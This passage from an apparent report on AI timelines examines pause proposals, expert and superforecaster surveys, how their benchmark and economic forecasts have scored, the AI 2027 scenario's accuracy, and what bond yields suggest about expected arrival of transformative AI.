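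These proposals would affect forecasts differently. A wait between models adds a fixed delay for each new generation. If three more generations were needed, waits of 60 to 90 days would add six to nine months at most, and less if companies already spent some of that time on testing. A pause stops progress altogether for a while, but it helps only if it starts before the AI arrives.

Suppose AI has a constant chance of reaching some milestone each month and even odds of reaching it within a year. If a two-year pause begins in six months, there is a 29% chance that AI will reach the milestone before the pause starts.

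| | Chance within 1 year | Chance within 2.5 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 50% | 82% | 12 months |
| 20% chance of a pause | 46% | 72% | 14 months |
| Certain pause | 29% | 29% | 36 months |

A one in five chance of a two-year pause moves the median by only two months, but it raises the chance of a wait of more than two and a half years from 18% to 28%. If the pause were certain but began after 13 months, the median would not move, because the milestone would probably have passed already.

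A pause may also delay AI by less time than the pause lasts. If companies kept buying chips and the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, they would have about six times as many after two years. In Greenblatt's formula, using them all for research would make algorithms improve 2.3 times as fast. A company with a year of work left when a two-year pause began would need just over five months to finish once the pause ended, so the pause would delay the company by about 17 months. Limits on buying chips would prevent companies from catching up this way.

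The length of the delay also depends on how many developers take part. If only the leading company stops, a competitor six months behind would reach the same point six months later, however long the leader waited. The employees' statement calls for an international effort, and Erdil and Kokotajlo both think the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence may require a global treaty.

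Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, so his 2027 forecast for automated AI research is partly a warning. If governments acted on the warning and AI research was still not fully automated in 2030, that would not show the forecast was wrong. The forecast would be harder to judge after a few 90-day waits, because forecasters would first have to agree on whether those waits counted as a substantial slowdown.

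## Surveys and forecasting panels, and how their forecasts have scored

Kokotajlo, Patel and Erdil look at much the same evidence and give dates more than a decade apart, partly because they are forecasting different events. Surveys and forecasting panels pool answers from hundreds or thousands of people. The average is often more accurate than most of the individual answers because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But averaging doesn't remove an error that most people share, and in 2025 and 2026 most groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve on difficult tests.

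### Who answers

A survey's results can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could do at least 80% of their own job by then. The staff have seen more of what the best models can do, but people who expect rapid progress are probably also more likely to join an AI company.

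The largest regular survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, which ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to avoid hearing only from people with strong opinions by offering $50 for taking part and mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation. The response rate was 15%, while a similar survey by another team got 4%.

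*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compared the people who replied to its survey with a sample of those who didn't. Researchers in industry and those with many citations were less likely to reply. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so most of them were experts in AI but not in forecasting it.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey of a standing panel known as LEAP, which began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes superforecasters, who have a proven record on short-range questions, and members of the public. "Expert" is meant broadly, as 63 of the 277 experts who answered the second round were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy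 think tanks (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

### How many answers become one date

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on a curve, such as the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's points and average the curves. The survey's median is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which is not the same as the middle respondent's answer.

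Suppose three people each think a milestone has a constant yearly chance of arriving, and their medians are 5, 10 and 200 years away. The middle answer is 10 years. The average of their probability curves reaches 50% after 13.5 years but doesn't reach 80% until about year 147, although the first two people's own curves reach 80% within 12 and 23 years. The third person has only a small effect on the pooled median but almost completely determines the 80% date. Some respondents answer "never", which AI Impacts treats as 100 million years.

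Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. LEAP usually reports the median panellist's answer instead of an average curve, so LEAP and AI Impacts dates would differ somewhat even if the same people had answered the same question.

A large sample measures the average researcher's opinion precisely, but it doesn't solve this problem. Individual forecasts in 2023 varied widely, so most of them must be far from the truth.

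### How wording moves the date

The clearest example is in the 2023 survey, where the forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. In both questions, machines had to do the work better and more cheaply than people, and AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

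AI Impacts assigned its questions at random, so differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they note two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast when four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a hard case just before answering could easily lead someone to give a later date.

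The gap has exceeded 60 years in every round whose results for both questions are public.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

A smaller change in wording also matters. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents a probability and asked for the year by which the milestone would be that likely. It gave the other half a year and asked for the probability. For the question about every task, the first group's median was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. The published date of 2047, 24 years away, combines both groups' answers.

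AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years for the field to reach human level. This is close to the answers about tasks and far from the 93 years for occupations, so it is some reason to give the earlier date more weight. The evidence is weak, though, because the calculation assumes steady progress, and most respondents said progress in their field had sped up.

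The changes over time are more informative than any single date, because the survey wording stayed nearly the same. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a 14-month period in which ChatGPT was released.

### LEAP and Metaculus

LEAP asked its panel about AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

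The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so the expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which would be some time in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different experts.

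The forecast event is also agreement among panellists that AGI has arrived, which may come later than AGI itself. LEAP asks about agreement because it needs a way to settle the question, but such questions are easy to misread. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises an earlier item about the speed of AI progress. Panellists had to predict how other panellists would answer, and LEAP reported the results as probabilities. Someone who is 90% sure that progress will be rapid, but expects a third of the panel to call it something else even then, should answer 60%. The LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that the error did not affect its main findings.

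Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post and revise forecasts, have given much earlier dates. According to Grace and colleagues, the site's median date for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Metaculus judges whether AGI has arrived by lists of required abilities, with separate "weak" and "strong" versions. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's estimates have fallen from about 50 years away to about five, even for questions that require robotic abilities.

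| Group | When asked | Milestone | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation automatable | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2047 |
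| Metaculus users | 2025 | AGI, judged by required abilities | 2031 |

Every forecast in the table is older than METR's November report on Anthropic, which led the AI Futures Project to move its dates earlier. But the LEAP panel had seen most of the progress of the past year, and its dates were still about 20 years later than those of Kokotajlo and his colleagues.

The LEAP panel expects AI to have large effects before AGI arrives. LEAP asked its experts how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would reach the top two levels, which are for technologies at least as important as agriculture. That is higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the median expert's answers. LEAP defines AGI as a system better than most professionals at every office job, and AI could change the world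 without meeting that standard.

### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of AGI cannot be scored yet, but many shorter-range forecasts by the same groups can. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks, and by mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, though. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than both groups had expected on three benchmarks, including a test of competition mathematics, and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

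Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, found the same pattern in more recent forecasts, including his own (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Most panellists predicted lower scores. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

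Experts also underestimated AI's progress in competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts expected AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. AI scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

Todd thinks he made two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated test scores as rising by a fixed number of points each year, when they usually follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of a correct answer grow by a steady factor. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in a year, the odds roughly double. If they keep growing at that rate, the score reaches 69% after four more years, compared with 30% if it gains five points a year.

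METR's 80% time horizon nearly reached the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 while the survey was still open. The record was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave began. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which still looked reasonable in October.

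The panel's longer forecast is harder to understand, because the median expert seems to have expected the trend to hold for eight months and then slow sharply. The median forecast gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. The horizon would have to double about every seven months to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, which matches METR's long-run trend. After that, it would have to double only every two and a half to three years to reach eight hours in 2030. These are separate medians, so they may not reflect any one expert's view, and people who are unsure whether a trend will last should give later dates than the trend does. Even so, 2030 is much later than the trend implies, since doubling every seven months from the May result would bring the horizon to eight hours in early 2027.

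Some benchmark forecasts were accurate or too high. The website AI Digest invited people to predict AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was mostly about right on benchmarks related to AI research. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, respondents predicted 88% and the best score was 81%. Todd's "almost everyone" is therefore too strong, although the people who chose to take the survey probably followed AI more closely than most.

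### The Millennium Prize problems

The biggest errors were about mathematics. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI, given a list of famous unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, could solve one without further human help. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do this. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, released in 2026, the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, according to Todd.

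An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the researchers had forecast. AI Impacts had asked when the task would become feasible, meaning when a leading laboratory could build a system to do it within a year. That point came before the proof, so the researchers' error was slightly larger. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

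A median of 2054 still allowed for an early success, implying about a 4% chance by September 2026 if the yearly chance was constant. The LEAP experts did somewhat better. In August and September 2025, they gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. Todd gave 7%. One event happening after a 10% forecast does not prove the forecast was bad, but this one came in the same period as several other errors in the same direction.

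Todd, like many others, had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The result also weakens the earlier evidence that AI researchers can predict the order in which abilities will arrive, even though they are bad at predicting the dates.

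### Forecasts of economic effects

Forecasts about money and work were closer, though many were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd thinks only his own forecast, of $225 billion for the leading companies, may turn out too high.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
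|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey: 88% | 81% |
| Famous unsolved mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
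| Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most panellists: 4% | 5.7% |

Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. This was an easier forecast, because the whole economy usually changes slowly, but people who argued that high test scores would take time to affect ordinary work still deserve credit for it. Someone who foresaw the mathematics results and concluded that unemployment would soar in 2026 would have been wrong.

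### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many numbers and dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged their grades for many separate predictions to estimate that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later 75%.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the forecasting model, but only 66% as fast as in the published graph, which contained an error.

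The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Combining the results by category gave between 58% and 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures and published their data, so self-interest is less of a worry here than with most people who grade their own forecasts.

A pace below 100% delays later events by more than earlier ones. The scenario began in April 2025 and reached superintelligence about 33 months later, at the end of 2027. At 65% of that pace, superintelligence would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. At 75%, it would arrive around December 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but the pace may change. By November 2026, the authors thought that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

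Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, and estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90% of the pace it predicted. The scenario underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Company leaders

AI executives have predicted some of the earliest dates, and several of their predictions have failed. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. Dario Amodei said that AI would begin writing 90% of code between June and September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, counts all three as misses. The only correct prediction among the five it had settled by September 2026 was that AI would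 win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Todd judges the executives much less harshly. He finds that they were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done quite well. The two verdicts are compatible. The website counts a prediction as wrong if its date passes, even if the event happens soon afterwards, while Todd looks at how late it was. The website also selects the most prominent predictions and has only five results. Forecasters who were right 60% of the time would still get at most one of five right about 9% of the time.

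Amodei's most important prediction is still open. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. This AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work on its own for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, proposes judging the prediction clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI plainly cannot do all or virtually all AI research, most remote scientific research or most remote white-collar work.

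Redwood Research put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because existing trends implied later dates. It expected METR's time horizons to reach about 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Both horizon forecasts were too low. METR reported an 80% horizon of three hours in May and 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November, on a harder set of tasks.

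Redwood Research also worked out that, if Anthropic was right, AI should by September 2026 make research engineers about five times as fast and usually succeed at engineering tasks that take many months. Anthropic's staff now report an even larger speedup, but their estimates are unreliable. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of internal research tasks that take four to eight hours, far behind that schedule, though Anthropic's agents may do better. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35 to 65% chance of a system roughly this capable by the end of 2027, six months after the proposed deadline.

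### From short-range scores to a date for AGI

*AI 2027* and the executives have scored better so far than the superforecasters, but this may be much weaker evidence for their AGI dates than it seems, because many of the recent results have the same cause. If companies found a better way to train models in 2024, scores in mathematics, programming and METR's tasks would all rise together, and anyone who expected fast progress for any reason would have forecast all of them well.

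Suppose one forecaster expects AGI around 2030 and another around 2050, and you give the first a 25% chance of being right and the second 75%. The first had predicted recent progress on a benchmark with eight times the probability that the second had. That progress should raise your estimate for the first forecaster to 73%. If five independent benchmarks each favoured the first forecaster by the same amount, your estimate should rise above 99.9%. But if all five improved for the same reason, it should stay near 73%.

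The second forecaster might also have expected fast progress on benchmarks. Someone can accept every result in mathematics and still give a late date because AI cannot learn a job from experience, or because LEAP's definition covers every office occupation. A wrong forecast about FrontierMath is a reason to doubt that person's judgement, but it is weak evidence about the obstacle that worries them. Evidence from ordinary work would be more useful, and so far it is closer to what cautious forecasters expected.

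A group's past errors may not continue. Superforecasters underestimated AI the most in the 2022 tournament, but by 2026 they had largely adjusted for this themselves. Their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', and they expected the eight-hour horizon in 2028, while the experts expected it in 2030. Moving the superforecasters' dates a few years earlier to account for their old bias could correct the same mistake twice.

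Many people who made slow forecasts in 2025 expected AI progress to return to its older, slower trend, and it did not. This matters for AGI because anyone whose date of 2050 depended on that slowdown should now give an earlier one. LEAP panellists had some chance to revise their views between their first and eighth waves, but most changed them only a little. The average expert's expected impact of AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's ten-point scale.

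## What interest rates say about expected dates

Some economists look to the bond market for evidence of when investors expect AGI, because investors who lend money for decades can lose a lot by misjudging the future, while survey respondents lose nothing if their date is wrong. These economists study the real interest rate, which is the return a lender earns above inflation. Many governments sell inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so anyone can look up the real rate for the next ten years, and in some countries for much longer.

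### Why powerful AI should raise real rates

Lending means giving up some consumption now in exchange for more later. People have less reason to lend if they expect to be much richer later, because an extra thousand dollars will matter less to them. They also have less reason to lend if they think they may be dead by then. In both cases they save less and try to borrow more, so the real interest rate has to rise until enough of them are willing to lend.

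The standard formula, which economists call the Ramsey rule, is

*r* = *δ* + *θg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person. *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *θ* is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. *δ* is the rate at which people discount the future even if they will be no richer. It is the sum of impatience and the yearly risk of death. For AI, the relevant risk is human extinction. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2% and *θ* = 1, the real rate is 3%. Adding an extinction risk of 5% a year would raise it to 8%.

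Now suppose there is no extinction risk, but people expect growth of 2% a year for five years and then 20% a year for the next five. With *δ* = 1% and *θ* = 1, the interest rate is 3% in the first period and 21% in the second, so a ten-year bond should pay about 12% a year.

Investors who are unsure whether the boom will come will accept a much lower interest rate than investors who are certain it will. A bond that pays $1 in ten years is worth 74 cents today if the boom never comes and 30 cents if it does. At even odds, the bond is worth 52 cents, which implies an annual interest rate of 6.5%.

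| Chance of the boom | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 12.0% |

The boom adds nine points to interest rates if it is certain, but an even chance of it adds only 3.5. Bonds are worth most in the futures where people stay relatively poor, so those futures influence the price most.

### Do rates follow growth expectations?

In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this argument to challenge short AI timelines. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

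Their paper from that November, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), tests whether rates follow growth expectations. (It was later retitled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.) Most earlier researchers had estimated real rates by using past inflation to guess what inflation lenders expected. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries, along with professional forecasters' ten-year expectations for growth and inflation in 89 countries. They also subtracted an estimate of each government's default risk.

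When expected growth rose by one point, ten-year real rates typically rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, with an average of 0.53, which is an estimate of *θ*. If it is right, a boom of the kind described above that was certain to happen would raise the ten-year rate by almost five points instead of nine. But this extrapolates far beyond the data, because the economists left out cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a point between consecutive surveys.

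Changes in expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. Chow and colleagues reply that transformative AI would be a large enough shock to outweigh everything else. Their reply is reasonable if investors are nearly certain it is coming. But if they give the boom a 10% chance, it adds only 0.6 points, which ordinary economic news could easily hide.

Some direct evidence shows that people save less when they expect to die sooner. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives and led people to save more. There is much less evidence about risks that a whole population shares.

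Chow and colleagues think bonds are a better guide than AI companies' shares, partly because extinction would make shares worthless while fast growth might make them more valuable.

### Why real yields have risen

Real yields, the real rates that bonds pay at their current prices, are now much higher than when Chow and colleagues made their argument. The US ten-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. On 4 December 2026 it was 2.90%, up from 1.85% a year earlier, according to Vizer's *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (2026). Since 2003 it has been higher only during the panic of late 2008 and on a few days this autumn. Robertson's *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) put the 30-year real yield at around 3% in August, close to an 18-year high.

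If AI were the only reason for the past year's rise of 1.05 points, the rise would imply that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of the boom from zero to about 17%. But Robertson reports other causes, including heavy government borrowing, borrowing by AI companies, strong economic growth and expected increases in central banks' interest rates. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. If AI accounted for a fifth of the year's rise, the implied chance would be 3.5%.

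The economist Robin Brooks mainly blames the US budget deficit for higher yields. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) argues that data on saving and investment point overwhelmingly to government borrowing. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) adds that long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. If spending on data centres had been pushing yields up, yields should have fallen as investors began to worry about that spending. This is a good test of whether AI borrowing raises yields, but a weaker test of growth expectations, because investors can worry about permits for data centres next year and still expect AI to transform the economy in ten years.

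Another way to look for the cause is to split the yield into parts. The ordinary ten-year yield, which includes expected inflation, rose 0.90 points over the year. Vizer cites a New York Fed model that attributes about 0.54 points of that rise to higher expected short-term rates and 0.36 to the extra return investors demand for lending for ten years. Worries about government debt should mainly raise the extra return, while expectations of fast growth should mainly raise expected short-term rates. A central bank's plan to keep rates high to fight inflation would also raise expected short-term rates.

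The timing of a rise can also mislead. The ten-year real yield climbed from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November, and on 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. Investors may have been reacting to these events, but ten days of yields are too few to separate the effect of AI news from the effects of everything else that happened.

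### What happens when companies release new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) reduce this problem by looking at many dates together. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. US government bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall typically began two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model.

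To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. Within 15 trading days of a release, the falls in longer-term yields were larger than chance would usually produce. The evidence was weaker over 30 days either side. After a correction for testing many maturities, chance alone would produce a result that strong about 13% of the time.

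Splitting the releases by how the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved made the pattern clearer. The date moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which seemed to be good news for AI progress, and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17. For these, the corrected probability of a chance result was below 1% over the shorter period and 4% over the longer one. Leaving out certain pairs or trios of releases makes the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall.

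This is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts if better AI means faster growth. In a simple model with *θ* = 2, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is extinction or such abundance that bonds no longer matter. Over 30 releases, the drop in expected annual growth would total about 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that better models made investors expect a much poorer future, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

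### Who expects to gain

The Ramsey rule assumes everyone gets richer together, but bond prices depend on the people who buy bonds. In Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. Other people may miss out on those gains and see their wages fall, so they want more safe savings.

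Whether unequal gains from AI raise or lower interest rates depends heavily on the details of the model. In an earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca also assumed that income from AI would go to the wealthy. In that model, people race to build up wealth before AI arrives, which pushes one-year rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the race.

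*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This could be because investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but the two kinds of model also differ in other ways.

Another possible explanation is that AI-driven growth would make US government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return on it (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026, *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*). If so, the cost of insuring against a US default should also fall around AI releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that cost.

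Uncertainty can lower rates too, because people save more when they cannot predict their future income. In a common version of the formula, *r* = *δ* + *θg* − ½*θ*²*v*, where *v* is the variance of growth. If *θ* is 2 and growth typically varies by 10 percentage points from year to year, the last term lowers the rate by two points. Andrews and Farboodi found that changes in uncertainty explained very little of the falls in rates around AI model releases.

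Expected growth would also not raise interest rates if people cared only about how much they had compared with others, or if new products kept extra money as valuable to them as it is now. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions but point out that a risk of extinction would still raise rates.

### Why informed investors might not correct the price

Investors may not know how soon powerful AI will arrive. AI researchers and superforecasters underestimated much of the progress of 2025 and 2026, and bond traders may have done no better. The usual reply is that a few well-informed investors can correct a wrong price because they profit from doing so. In the earlier example, the ten-year bond loses about 60% of its value when the rate rises from 3% to 12%. An investor who foresaw the rise could borrow such bonds, sell them and buy them back later for much less.

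This trade pays off only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. Investors can't collect a profit if AI causes human extinction, and if AI makes everyone rich, the profit comes when extra money matters least. The investor must also cover the interest on the borrowed bonds while waiting, and may have to close the trade at a loss if rates fall first. A small group with the right forecast could therefore run out of money long before moving a market as large as the one for US government debt.

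Technology companies are making a much larger bet on AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025 and expected to spend about twice that in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter infer that the companies expect high but very uncertain economic growth. Their executives may know more about AI than bond investors do, or may just be more optimistic.

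### Reading a date from yields

If investors were certain about the future, comparing bonds of different lengths would show when they expect the boom to begin. In the example, a five-year bond pays 3% a year and a ten-year bond pays 12%. The second five years must therefore pay (10 × 12% − 5 × 3%) / 5, or 21% a year, so investors expect the boom to begin after about five years.

When investors are unsure, we cannot infer both how likely the boom is and how soon it will come from a single yield. A 25% chance that 20% growth begins after five years raises the ten-year rate by 1.6 points, and so does a 50% chance that it begins after eight years. An extinction risk of 1.6% a year would have the same effect. An eight-year bond would help to distinguish the first two cases, since its rate would rise by 1.4 points in the first and not at all in the second. But investors would disagree about the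 starting year, which would make the cases harder to distinguish, and real yields can rise by a point in a year for other reasons.

Interest rates also depend on what people expect to consume, so if TED-AI arrived in 2028 but businesses took decades to make good use of it, ten-year yields might hardly change. A real yield of 2.9% is therefore compatible with the AI Futures Project's dates. It is much harder to reconcile with investors being confident that growth will reach 20% a year by the early 2030s and that they will share in it. If investors were confident of both, a ten-year bond would have to pay between 6.5% and 12% above inflation, with *δ* at 1% and *θ* between 0.5 and 1.

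## Choosing what to do when the date is unknown

Bond yields do not settle when powerful AI will arrive, and neither do surveys or trends, so people have to plan without a date. The usual rule is to estimate how much good an action would do if AI arrived in each possible period, multiply each estimate by the probability of that period, and add up the results:

expected value = Σ *p*(*t*) × *v*(*t*).

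Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that AI arrives in period *t*, and *v*(*t*) is the value of the action if AI arrives then. The best action has the highest total. The table applies the rule to four plans, using Kokotajlo's early-2026 probabilities for each US presidential term and invented scores for the plans.

| Plan | Current term (28%) | Next term (35%) | Following term (13%) | Later (24%) | Expected value |
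|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4.7 |
| Medium-term | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4.1 |
| Long-term | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Mixed | 6 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6.0 |

Kokotajlo's median was 2030, which falls in the next term. Someone who planned only for the median would choose the medium-term plan, which comes third overall because it is useless if AI arrives during the current term. The mixed plan is second best in every period but has the highest expected value.

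The median also doesn't show how likely an early arrival is. Two forecasters could share a median of 2038 while one gives a 5% chance of arrival before 2029 and the other gives 35%. An emergency plan might be essential if the chance is 35% but a waste of money if it is 5%.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, is about planning with this much uncertainty. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI spans almost a century. In a July 2026 interview, four months before METR's report on Anthropic, Ord told Wiblin that his median was still 2038 but that he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

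Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not carry on as if it won't. The second is to wait until the date becomes clear. Ord thinks that will probably not happen until AI is already transforming the world, when only blunt, hurried responses will be left.

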